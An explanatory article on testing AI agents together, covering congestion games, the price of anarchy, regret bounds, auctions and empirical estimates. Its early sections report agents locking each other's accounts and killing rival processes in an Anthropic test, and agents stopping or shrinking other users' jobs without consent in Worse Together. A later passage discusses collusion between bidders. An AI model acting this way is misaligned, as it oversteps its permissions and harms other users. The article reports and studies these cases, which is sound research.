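# Testing how AI agents behave together: congestion games, simulated markets, swarm simulations and the price of anarchy

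## Why agents are tested together, and what such a test consists of

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Companies and private users use agents for jobs such as booking, buying, trading and writing code, and in many of these jobs agents draw on the same resource as other agents. Multi-agent testing means placing several agents in one environment, letting them act, and measuring what they produce as a group. It supplements the more usual evaluation, in which one agent is scored on a set of tasks it does alone.

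An agent's individual score can be misleading. Suppose a loading bay behind a shopping street takes two vans per half-hour, and five courier firms each have an agent that books slots. Tested alone, each agent does well. It finds the earliest free slot, books it and tells the driver. When all five run together, they all request 8:00. Three requests fail, and those three agents all request 8:30. After a few weeks, some agents send their bookings at midnight to get in first, and some take a spare slot in case of traffic, which leaves fewer for the rest. Vans still queue in the street, even though no agent has malfunctioned.

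The clash at 8:00 happens because the agents resemble one another. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this by asking 16 language models and 301 people open questions, such as naming any city in the world. With no reward for matching or differing, two independent copies of the same model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, while two people did so 14% of the time. When the instructions rewarded answering differently from a partner, people still matched 4% of the time and models 27%. The models varied widely under that reward, with copies of DeepSeek-R1 matching 11% of the time and copies of Gemma3-27B 93%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates have probably changed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same tendency in its research post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent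 systems* (2026). In one software project, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of the code the same name.

Resemblance does harm because it stops individual deviations from cancelling out. Take N agents, let σ² be the variance of each agent's deviation from the correct action, and let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' deviations. The variance of the group's average deviation is then

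(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the group grows, the left-hand term shrinks and the right-hand term stays the same. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated these quantities from the trades of seven language models in 64 invented market situations. A single model's variance was 0.021, of which averaging cannot remove 0.010. At those values, the average of a hundred agents has a variance of about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if the agents were independent. The correlation was also higher between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same developer. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the trend with capability is based on less data than its statistical significance suggests.

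*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that each agent's behaviour changes the conditions under which the others act. The environment therefore changes too quickly for last week's test score to remain valid. In a test by Anthropic, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and none was told about the others. Over four hours, the agents locked one another's accounts and wrote scripts that shut down competing processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. A lone agent with the same job would simply have rewritten the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a slower problem, in which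 agents adapt their reading of a task to one another until the group follows a different brief from the one its users gave, without any single error having started it.

If a courier holds a spare slot, almost all of the inconvenience falls on the other couriers. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth, and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. Frequent requests were a sensible way for any one agent to get its jobs through, but one run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs.

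Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Testing one agent against scripted others can only partly reveal these failures. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson accepts that a single-agent test might in theory produce the same worrying behaviour, but argues that it cannot show how a larger group would develop. In August 2026 Anderson found very few multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. The examples were some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

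### A game with two agents

Game theory provides terms for describing these situations. A game consists of a set of agents, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each agent under every combination of choices. The payoff is a number representing how much the outcome is worth to that agent. In the table below, agents A and B each book for a different courier, and each can book either the one slot it needs or that slot and a spare. The payoffs are the euros saved per day compared with parking on the street, and A's payoff is listed first.

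| | B books one slot | B books two slots |
|---|---|---|
| A books one slot | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A books two slots | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B books one slot, A gets 6 from booking one and 8 from booking two. If B books two, A gets 1 from booking one and 3 from booking two. Booking two slots is therefore A's best response either way, and because the table is symmetric, it is also B's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. The only one here is for both agents to book two slots.

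Welfare is the total value that an outcome gives to everyone counted. At the equilibrium it is 6. If both agents book one slot it is 12, which is the optimum, the highest welfare that a planner directing both agents could reach. Each agent would then get 6 instead of 3, but neither can bring about this outcome alone. Equilibrium welfare divided by the optimum is 0.5. A game's price of anarchy is this ratio calculated at its worst equilibrium.

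An agent's regret is how much better it would have done with its best alternative if the others' choices had stayed the same. When both agents book one slot, each has a regret of 2, because booking a second slot would have scored 8 instead of 6. When both book two, neither could have scored higher by choosing differently, so regret is zero. Low regret is therefore no evidence of a good result for the group. In a scripted test, an agent that books two slots gets the higher score whichever choice the tester scripts for B, so a developer who selects agents by that score ends up with agents that together produce the worst outcome in the table.

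Agents can also fail because they cannot coordinate on one of several good equilibria. Suppose two vans need the bay, two equally good slots are free, and each slot takes one van. The agents succeed if they choose different slots. This game has two equilibria that involve no chance, and both are optimal, but identical agents have no basis for deciding which of them should take the earlier slot. Ballestero and colleagues prove that two copies of a program without randomness, given the same input, fail every time. An agent that picks uniformly at random among n slots avoids the other with probability (n − 1)/n whatever the other does, or 90% of the time with ten slots. A fee for unused slots would change the payoffs in the table above, but it would not help two copies that always choose 8:00.

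Researchers studied such games with much simpler programs long before language models. In 1973 Robert Rosenthal began the formal study of congestion games, in which the cost of a resource depends on how many use it. In Brian Arthur's El Farol problem of 1994, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only when it is not full. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game in 1997, where whoever picks the less crowded of two sides wins. This was agent-based modelling, in which the researcher writes a rule for each participant, runs the whole population and observes the total. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) recounts that simple agents with diverse strategies kept attendance close to capacity, while attendance swung between too high and too low when agents reasoned alike. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady,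 2026) reports that in versions with trading agents, speculators' gains shrink as their number grows. In real markets, many researchers attribute the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices, to automated trading programs reacting to one another. Testers have to measure how language models behave because nobody writes their rules in advance, as researchers did for the agents in these earlier models.

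### The five pieces of a test

A test of agents together needs an environment with rules, a population of agents, some pressure, a baseline and a measure. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes an unusually complete example. In one of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each have an agent, and all the agents run their jobs overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

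The environment determines what agents can see and do. Here they can start, shrink and stop jobs, including other people's, and can message each other. These details alone can produce a result. In another environment, personal assistants fill a shared food order or holiday booking, and one user has a special request. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request, but in only 47–67% was the message in its working context when it ordered, because an agent could check out before its messages came in. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed runs, blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Claude Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, against 46% of reruns without the block, so a good part of what looked like disregard for another user was a fault in message delivery.

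For the population, the tester chooses how many agents take part, which models they run on and whose goals they serve. Size can change the result. In the token-budget environment, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol, though the larger teams also faced different scenarios. The mix of models can matter too. Chong and colleagues had eleven agents play the minority game, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a payoff of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A single agent on the stronger model earned 0.11 more per round than the others, a lead too small to separate from chance. When six agents ran on the stronger model, they earned 0.33 less per round than the five weaker ones. This was a pilot with one to three runs per setting. Cost is one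 reason such tests stay small. A single pass through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together*, with teams on Claude Opus 5, processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

Pressure is whatever makes the agents' choices conflict. Without it, any agent passes, as when five vans have ten empty bays to choose from. The most common form is scarcity. In one scenario, four users' jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Another form is a shock, which changes conditions partway through the test. Ross and colleagues moved the true value of a simulated share from 100 to 120 and later to 90 to see whether the price would follow. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that testers introduce controlled faults into single agents or into the channels between them. The harshest form is an adversary, a participant built to exploit the others. The choice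 of pressure can reverse a test's result. In the market of Ross and colleagues, prices were closer to true value when there were more language-model traders, but when every trader received the same misleading commentary, having more of them led to larger errors.

A baseline is the simple rule or outcome against which the tester compares the agents. The simplest is a coin flip. In the minority game, independent coin flips give a volatility of 1 on the scale that Chong and colleagues use. Eleven copies of the weaker Gemini model also gave 1.00, while eleven copies of the stronger one gave 2.59, so the stronger model did worse than chance at spreading out. *Worse Together* uses a more demanding baseline, a coordinator, which is one agent that serves all the users. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator reached 64% of the optimum on the token budget, teams whose agents could talk reached 30%, and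 teams that could not talk reached 7%. The coordinator had no peers, so conflict between agents cannot explain the 36 points it fell short of the optimum. The 34 points between the coordinator and the teams that could talk come from splitting the work, although the coordinator also saw every request from the start, which no team member did. Adding a team lead with instructions to rank jobs by value raised teams of four and eight above the coordinator, so separate agents could achieve the better result but had lacked anyone to set priorities.

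A test of agents together has to measure the outcome for the whole group. For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues gave each job a value, searched all combinations of jobs for the most valuable set that fitted the limits, and divided the value that the agents completed by that optimum. This ratio is a realised efficiency, which compares the welfare measured in a test with the optimum, whether or not the agents are at an equilibrium. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A tester who looked only at the total would count this as an improvement, even though it presumably harmed the users whose jobs were affected. This is a reason to record each user's outcome alongside the total. The count of interference depends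 on another language model's judgement of what counted as consent, which the researchers did not check against human judges.

### Kinds of evidence

Sandbox tests of this sort are one source of evidence among several, and each source answers a different question.

- Worst-case theory proves how far any equilibrium in a class of games can fall short of the optimum.
- Estimates from data put a figure on what a system already in use loses through its participants' separate choices.
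- Congestion experiments show whether AI agents spread out over a limited resource or crowd it.
- Simulated markets, in which agents trade inside a closed sandbox, show what happens to prices and trade when the agents multiply or conditions suddenly change.
- Tests for collusion reveal whether some agents coordinate at the expense of customers or of the joint goal, with or without an instruction to do so.
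- With an adversarial agent in the population, a tester learns how much damage one hostile participant can do.
- Swarm simulations, with dozens to thousands of agents, bring out patterns that a small group is too small to produce.
- Trials with real people and real goods show how much of all this holds outside the simulation.

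## Worst-case theory: the price of anarchy and its bounds

A tester can sometimes calculate how badly a group of agents could do before running them. Game theorists have proved limits on the loss for whole classes of games, such as all road networks in which delay grows in proportion to traffic. These limits hold for every game in the class if the agents behave as the proof assumes.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed measuring the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the optimum. They called it the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou introduced the name "price of anarchy" in 2001. They had internet traffic in mind, where users act selfishly and no authority minimises the total delay. Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium to see how close selfish users could come to it. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009),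 in the journal version of *Worst-case Equilibria*, explain that they chose the worst equilibrium to measure the loss from having no coordination at all. With this choice, nobody has to predict which equilibrium the agents will reach.

Two agents each have one unit of traffic to send over one of two identical links. The delay on a link equals the traffic on it, and the system is judged by the load on the busier link. A planner would put one agent on each link, for a maximum load of 1. If each agent instead picks a link by flipping a fair coin, neither can do better by changing its own odds, since the other is equally likely to be on either link, so this is an equilibrium. Half the time both agents pick the same link and the maximum load is 2, so the average is 1.5. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that on two identical links, the expected maximum load at equilibrium is at most 3/2 times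 the optimum, whatever the number of agents and the size of their traffic.

The two agents could also settle on separate links, which is an optimal equilibrium. The price of stability is the ratio between the best equilibrium and the optimum, so in this network it is 1. When the price of stability is near 1 but the price of anarchy is far from 1, there is a good outcome that no agent would gain by leaving alone, and a coordinator who can only make suggestions may be able to steer the agents to it. For the two courier agents that each book one or two slots, the only equilibrium is the bad one, so both ratios are 0.5 and suggestions would not help.

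These numbers follow two conventions. If the outcome is a cost, such as minutes of delay, the ratio is at least 1 and larger is worse. If the outcome is welfare, the ratio is at most 1 and smaller is worse. Some authors invert the welfare ratio, so a value of 2 in one paper can describe the same loss as 0.5 in another. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the worst ratio that any game in the class can produce.

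### Pigou's two roads

The standard example for costs goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A thousand drivers want to get from A to B and can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road takes one minute however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is therefore never slower, and at equilibrium all thousand drivers take it. Each needs one minute, so the total is 1,000 minutes.

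A planner who sends x drivers down the narrow road gets a total, in minutes, of

x · (x/1000) + (1000 − x)

The total travel time is lowest at x = 500, when the 500 drivers on the narrow road need half a minute each and the 500 on the wide road need one minute each, which adds up to 750 minutes. The total at equilibrium is 1000 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 1000/750, or 4/3.

Compared with the equilibrium, the planner's solution halves the trip time of half the drivers and slows nobody, but selfish drivers would not keep to it. A driver who leaves the wide road cuts the trip from 1 minute to 0.501, but adds a thousandth of a minute to the trips of 500 other people, or half a minute in total. Each further driver who switches saves less and delays the others more, but they all switch anyway because the delay falls on someone else. A toll equal to the value of the delay each driver causes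 would keep the number of drivers on the other road at 500. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) states the general rule that, under mild conditions, the optimal routes are the ones selfish users would choose if they counted the extra delay they cause as their own.

The main result is that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network with linear delays, however large or complicated. Delays are linear if the delay on each road is ax + b, where x is the traffic and neither a nor b is negative. The result also assumes very many users, each of whom is a negligible part of the traffic. Pigou's two roads already reach this bound, as does the network of Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver down.

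Roughgarden and Tardos prove the bound by building up the optimal traffic in two stages. They first halve the equilibrium traffic on every road. With linear delays, this is an optimal way to route half as many drivers, and their total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Adding the remaining drivers, by whatever routes, adds at least another half of the equilibrium total. The optimal total is therefore at least three quarters of the equilibrium total. In Pigou's example, 500 drivers on the narrow road spend 250 minutes in total, and the other 500 add at least one minute each, counting the delay they cause others. The sum is 750 minutes, which equals the optimum.

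Steeper delays remove the limit. If the narrow road instead takes (x/1000)^d minutes, a higher d means the road stays fast for longer and then clogs more suddenly. All thousand drivers still take it at equilibrium, for a total of 1,000 minutes, but the planner can achieve a much lower total.

| d | Drivers a planner sends down the wide road | Lowest total, in minutes | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
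| 1 | 500 | 750 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 331 | 465 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 213 | 285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 18.3 |

At d = 100, moving 45 drivers to the wide road would save the other 955 almost their whole trip, but none of the 45 would gain by moving, so none does. As d grows, the lowest total approaches zero while the equilibrium stays at 1,000 minutes, so no single number can bound the ratio for all delay functions. A tester quoting a bound for a shared server must first measure how its delay rises with load, because a server that is quick until it is nearly full is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

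Roughgarden and Tardos did find a guarantee that holds for steep delays. If delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, the equilibrium total is no higher than the optimal total for twice as many drivers. With 2,000 drivers and a very steep narrow road, a perfect planner would still have to send about 1,000 of them down the wide road, and their trips would total about 1,000 minutes.

Worst cases can also be unrealistic. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, object that Pigou's narrow road takes no time when empty, which makes the wide road infinitely longer. Real commuters do not consider such detours. If drivers only consider routes that take at most twice as long as the quickest one when the roads are empty, the bound for delays with d = 4, a standard choice in traffic models, falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the alternative routes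 also share no roads or junctions. In detailed travel data from Singapore, close to 80% of commuters kept within this limit. A bound therefore improves when the analyst can rule out choices that the agents would never make, but for AI agents those choices would first have to be identified.

### Five halves for a small number of agents

AI agents that share a loading bay or a token budget are often few, so each accounts for a noticeable part of the demand, whereas one driver in a thousand hardly affects the others. The suitable model for a few agents is a congestion game with a finite number of agents. Each agent chooses one of the sets of resources open to it and incurs the cost of every resource in that set. If those costs are linear in the number of users, the worst ratio is 5/2, compared with 4/3 when each agent's effect is negligible. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the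 Price of Anarchy*, credits two groups of researchers who independently proved the bound of 5/2 and showed that it cannot be lowered.

Three agents are enough to reach the bound. Suppose there are six servers, A to F, and a server takes one minute per job when one agent uses it, two minutes when two agents use it, and so on. Each agent can run a short version of its job on two servers or a long version on three, and its total time is the sum of the times on the servers it uses.

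| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A, D | B, E, F |
| Agent 2 | B, E | C, D, F |
| Agent 3 | C, F | A, D, E |

If all three agents choose the short version, no two share a server. Each has a cost of 2, and the total of 6 is the optimum. If all three choose the long version, servers A, B and C have one user each and D, E and F have two. Each agent's cost is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the total is 15. If agent 1 alone switched to the short version, it would share A with agent 3 and D with both other agents, so its cost would still be 2 + 3 = 5. The same holds for agents 2 and 3, so this is an equilibrium, and the ratio of its total cost to the optimum is 15/6, or 5/2.

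The optimum is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switched to the long version would raise its own cost from 2 to 6. The price of stability in this example is therefore 1, and all of the loss comes from the agents settling on a worse equilibrium.

### The smoothness argument

Roughgarden noticed that many proofs of such bounds follow the same pattern, which he called a smoothness argument. Let s be the outcome that the agents reach and s* the optimum. Agent i pays C_i(s), and C(s) is the total over all agents. The notation (s*_i, s_-i) stands for the outcome in which agent i alone switches to its part of the optimum while all the others stay where they are. A game is smooth with the parameters λ and μ if, for every s and s*,

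sum of C_i(s*_i, s_-i) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s)

The left-hand side is the sum of the costs each agent would incur if it alone switched to its part of the optimum. If λ and μ are small, one agent's cost does not depend too heavily on what the others do. If s is a Nash equilibrium, the bound follows in four steps.

1. By definition, C(s) is the sum of what the agents pay, C_i(s).
2. No agent gains by switching alone, so C_i(s) is at most C_i(s*_i, s_-i) for each agent. C(s) is therefore at most the sum of C_i(s*_i, s_-i).
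3. Because the game is smooth, that sum is at most λC(s*) + μC(s). Hence C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).
4. Subtracting μC(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ, which is positive as long as μ is below 1, gives C(s)/C(s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

Congestion games with linear costs are smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. The bound is then (5/3)/(2/3), which is 5/2.

These two values come from counting users on one resource at a time. Consider a server that y agents use at the optimum and z agents use in the outcome s, with a cost equal to its number of users. If each of the y agents in turn switched to this server while all the others kept their choices in s, it would find at most z + 1 users there, including itself, so the y agents' costs would total at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers y and z, y(z + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². The total cost to the server's users is y² at the optimum and z² in s, so summing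 this inequality over all servers gives the smoothness condition. The argument still holds when the cost functions include constants.

The example with three agents and six servers can be used to check this. Each agent's cost would be 5 if it alone switched, so the left-hand side is 15. The right-hand side is (5/3) × 6 + (1/3) × 15 = 10 + 5 = 15. The two sides are equal, so the example reaches the bound exactly.

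### From an assumption about equilibrium to a measurement of regret

The assumption that AI agents will reach an equilibrium is a strong one. Some games have no equilibrium unless the agents randomise, and finding one that exists can take an impractical amount of computation. Smoothness arguments are useful because they rely on the equilibrium only in step 2, and only to compare each agent's cost with its cost under one alternative, its part of the optimum.

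A tester can measure a comparison of this kind. Let the agents play the same game for many rounds. An agent's average regret is its average cost minus the average cost of the best single choice it could have made in every round, with the other agents' actions unchanged. If agent i has average regret r_i, its average cost exceeds the average cost of always playing its part of the optimum by at most r_i. The remaining steps go through as before, and the result is

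average total cost ≤ (λC(s*) + sum of r_i)/(1 − μ)

With linear costs, this limit is 2.5 times the optimum plus 1.5 times the sum of the average regrets. If the three agents above each had an average regret of 0.4 minutes, their average total could be at most 15 + 1.8 = 16.8 minutes, or 2.8 times the optimum. If their regrets shrink towards zero over time, the limit approaches 2.5 times the optimum, even if the agents keep changing their choices.

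Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, proposed replacing the assumption of equilibrium with one of low regret. Some simple learning algorithms guarantee that their average regret will vanish over time, whatever the other agents do. Language models have no such guarantee, but Roughgarden points out that the bound applies whenever regret is low, whatever the reason. A tester can therefore run the agents, log every choice and compute the regrets from the log, without any theory of how the agents reason. This requires knowing how each agent would have fared under the choices it rejected, which can be calculated in a sandbox with written rules but usually has to be estimated in a deployed system.

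Agents can have low regret without having learned to avoid one another. In an example from Roughgarden, four agents choose among six slots, and each agent's cost is the number of agents in its slot. In every round, the agents occupy either slots 1, 3 and 5 or slots 2, 4 and 6, so two of them share a slot. They cycle evenly through all such arrangements, and each agent's average cost is 1.5, against 1 at the optimum. An agent that always used one fixed slot, such as slot 3, would be alone in half of the rounds and share with one other agent, on average, in the rest. Its average cost would also be 1.5, so each agent has zero regret. An agent that moved one slot along from its own choice in every round would always have been alone, but average regret compares an agent's play only with fixed choices.

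A related version of the bound applies to single-round tests, even when agents' choices are only roughly the best available. With linear costs, if no agent's cost is more than 10% above what its best alternative would give, the total is at most 2.9 times the optimum. The bound weakens quickly as this margin grows. It is 5 times the optimum at 50%, and from 200% upwards these values of λ and μ give no limit.

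Some games are not smooth, and their bounds do not carry over to agents that learn. In Roughgarden's example, each agent decides which connections to build, and everyone's cost becomes infinite if the network splits into separate parts. If one agent alone switches to its part of the optimum, the network may become disconnected, so no finite λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition. There are bounds for the equilibria of such games, but they depend on the assumption that the agents are at equilibrium. A tester who finds low regret in such a game cannot conclude that the group's cost is close to the optimum.

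### Auctions

Many agents compete for resources by bidding. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays that bid. The winner's payoff is the item's value to them minus the price. The price only moves money from the winner to the seller, so welfare equals the winner's value. An auction loses welfare when the item goes to someone who values it less than another bidder does.

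A bidder who bids the full value gains nothing by winning, so everyone bids less. How much less depends on how they expect the others to bid. This is usually analysed as a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder knows its own value and the probabilities of the others' values, and chooses the bid with the highest expected payoff. If two bidders' values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 euros, each bids half its value at equilibrium. The bidder with the higher value then always wins, so no welfare is lost.

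Welfare can be lost when the bidders' values lie in different ranges. For example, agent A's value may lie between 0 and 100 euros and agent B's between 0 and 200. A faces tougher competition, so it bids more aggressively. According to the equilibrium formulas in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2017), A bids about 55 euros when the item is worth 90 to it, while B bids about 49 when the item is worth 120 to it. A wins even though B values the item more, so 30 euros of welfare are lost.

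In auctions with more bidders, it is usually impossible to write down the equilibrium, but a short proof still shows that welfare is at least half the optimum. Let v be the highest value among the bidders and p the winning bid at equilibrium. The bidder with value v could bid v/2 instead. If that bid won, the payoff would be v/2. If it lost, p was at least v/2. In both cases the payoff from this alternative is at least v/2 − p, and the equilibrium payoff is at least as high on average. The other bidders' payoffs are not negative, so adding the seller's revenue p to all the payoffs gives an average welfare of at least v/2. As in the smoothness argument, the proof uses the equilibrium only to compare each bidder's payoff with one alternative.

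A well-chosen random bid in place of v/2 raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, about 63%. This guarantee holds even if the bidders' values are correlated, and in that case it cannot be improved. For independent values, earlier work had placed the exact figure between 74.3% and 86.9%. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, proved that it is 1 − 1/e², about 86.5%. In their worst case, one bidder always has the highest value and competes with many weaker ones. Each weaker bidder has almost no chance of winning, but together they win often enough to cause the loss.

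According to Jin and Lu's second paper, *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022), the higher figure of 86.5% requires independent values and a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. If the bidders merely have vanishing regret, only 63% is guaranteed, even with independent values. AI agents that run on the same model and read the same data probably don't have independent values either, so 63% is the safer figure to quote for a market of such agents.

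Jin and Lu also found that the price of stability for Bayes-Nash equilibria equals the price of anarchy, for both independent and correlated values. This means that in some auctions even the best equilibrium loses up to 13.5% of the welfare with independent values and up to 37% with correlated ones, so steering the bidders towards a better equilibrium would not help. But if a mediator may privately recommend a bid to each bidder, there is always a fully efficient outcome that the bidders have no reason to leave.

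Roughgarden and colleagues show that the 63% guarantee also holds when several items are sold at the same time in separate first-price auctions, provided that additional items are worth less to a bidder the more it already has. This condition fails when items are only useful together, for instance when a courier agent bids separately for a van and a driver and has no use for one without the other. No good guarantee exists for simple auctions in which bidders may have any preferences.

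### What lies outside the bounds

A bound limits the loss in every game of its class, including games no tester has thought to try, but it does not predict the loss in any particular game. A system with a price of anarchy of 5/2 may run at the optimum for years, so a tester who wants to know its usual performance still has to measure realised efficiency.

The bound does help interpret that measurement. Suppose the delays are linear and the agents' average cost is 3.2 times the optimum. By the regret formula, their average regrets must add up to at least (3.2 − 2.5)/1.5 = 0.47 times the optimal cost. If the regrets in the log are much lower, the tester's model of the delays is wrong.

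The theory gives no useful guarantee for agents whose regret stays high. For example, suppose two copies of a deterministic program request the same slot every morning. Either would have succeeded with any other slot, so their regret is as high on the hundredth day as on the first. Classical theory treats such behaviour as an early mistake that agents learn to avoid. Experiments are needed to find out whether language-model agents do learn to avoid it.

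Equilibrium only rules out gains that an agent could make alone, so the theory does not cover agents that plan together. Suppose an item is worth 100 euros to agent A and 90 to agent B. If they competed, A would win at a price of about 90. If B agrees not to bid, A can win with a bid of 1. This is not an equilibrium, because B could break the agreement and bid 2. The welfare is still 100, the best possible, so a tester who looked only at the welfare ratio would miss that the seller has lost almost all the revenue.

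Total delay can also hide an unequal burden. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou describe a network with as many identical links as agents, in which each agent picks a link at random. With a thousand of each, an agent's expected delay is about twice the optimum. But the busiest link carries about 5.5 agents on average, and this number grows without limit as the network gets larger. The network's price of anarchy is therefore small if the analyst counts the average agent's delay, but unbounded if the analyst counts the worst-off agent's. The optimum can also be unequal. In Pigou's example, half the drivers take twice as long as the others at the optimum, while all drivers take the same time at equilibrium.

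Roughgarden and Tardos assume that users are "selfish (but not malicious)". A malicious agent gains from other agents' losses, so it may choose a link because it is crowded. Most of the proofs do not cover such agents. Blum and colleagues studied three broad classes of games and showed that in many cases their guarantee stays the same even if some players behave arbitrarily or maliciously. This depends on the game, so a tester can rely on it only if it has been proved for the game being tested.

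Finally, the agents may be playing a different game from the one in the theorem. The auction bounds above assume that each bidder wants to maximise value minus price, but advertisers often give their bidding programs other instructions. Suppose agent A is told to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. One advertising slot is worth 100 euros to A, and nobody else wants it, so A gets it for almost nothing. Another slot is worth 1 euro to A and 100 to agent B, an ordinary bidder. A can bid slightly more than 100 for this slot and stay within its spending limit, and B cannot outbid A without making a loss. Neither agent has a reason to change its bid. The welfare is 101 out of a possible 200, well below 63%, although both agents are doing what their owners asked. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) therefore defines equilibrium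 by each bidder's own objective and derives a new price of anarchy. Before applying a published bound to AI agents, an operator has to check what instructions the agents have.

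## Estimating inefficiency from data

The operator of a road network or auction wants to know how much that particular system loses, and they can't learn this from a bound for a whole class of games. Researchers estimate the loss by dividing the system's total cost by the cost at the optimum, and often call the result an empirical price of anarchy. In most studies the ratio actually measures realised efficiency, because it is calculated from what people did.

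The performance of a running system is often easy to measure, for instance by timing trips. The optimum is harder to determine because nobody has observed it. To calculate it for a road network, an analyst has to know how many people want to travel between each pair of places, which routes they can take, and how the delay on each road changes with traffic. For an auction, the analyst has to know what the item is worth to each bidder.

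### How errors move the ratio

Suppose sensors on Pigou's two roads show all thousand drivers on the narrow road, each taking one minute. A delay of x/1000 minutes fits this observation and gives a price of anarchy of 1.33. A delay of (x/1000)^10 minutes fits equally well but gives 3.51. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs data from days when fewer drivers used the narrow road.

An error in estimating demand can raise or lower the estimated ratio. With a delay of x/1000 on the narrow road and only 500 drivers, everyone takes that road both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the ratio is 1. It rises to 1.33 with 1,000 drivers, then falls to 1.14 with 2,000 and 1.03 with 10,000, because by then most drivers have to take the wide road however a planner routes them. A ratio near 1 can therefore mean the network is so overloaded that better routing would hardly help. *Modeling Network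 Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) defines the price of anarchy for a given level of demand, so an estimate for Tuesday morning may be wrong for Saturday.

If the analyst overlooks an available route, the calculated optimum may be worse than the true one and the ratio too low. Including a route that is closed to most drivers has the opposite effect. The ratio also depends on how the analyst weighs one person's minute against another's. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) tests this on a model of Zurich's roads with 14,178 trips and a range of tolls. The toll at which the network was least efficient changed with the assumption about how to compare groups of users.

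Once the inputs are fixed, the optimum is a standard calculation. The analyst increases each road's travel time by the delay that one more driver would cause the others, then computes an equilibrium with these adjusted times. On Pigou's narrow road the adjusted time is 2x/1000 minutes, which equals the wide road's one minute at x = 500, the optimal number of drivers. Computers solve such problems so precisely that, in a real city, almost all of the error comes from the inputs. For example, *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2026) uses a benchmark network for Sioux Falls with 76 road links and 528 origin-destination pairs, and its equilibrium matches the reference solution to within six parts in a trillion.

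### Students in Singapore

*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses data from sensors that students in Singapore carried for up to four days. Each sensor scanned for Wi-Fi hotspots every 13 seconds, and software inferred the students' locations, trips and means of transport from the scans. After cleaning, the data covered 32,588 morning trips by 15,875 students to 89 schools.

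To estimate the optimum, they used Google's route planner to find the fastest trip from each neighbourhood to each school. In total, the recorded trips took 1.11 times as long as Google's trips in heavy traffic and 1.22 times as long as its trips in light traffic. This range is their estimate of the inefficiency. The ratio was about 1 for public transport, but for cars it was 1.40 in heavy traffic and 1.94 in light traffic.

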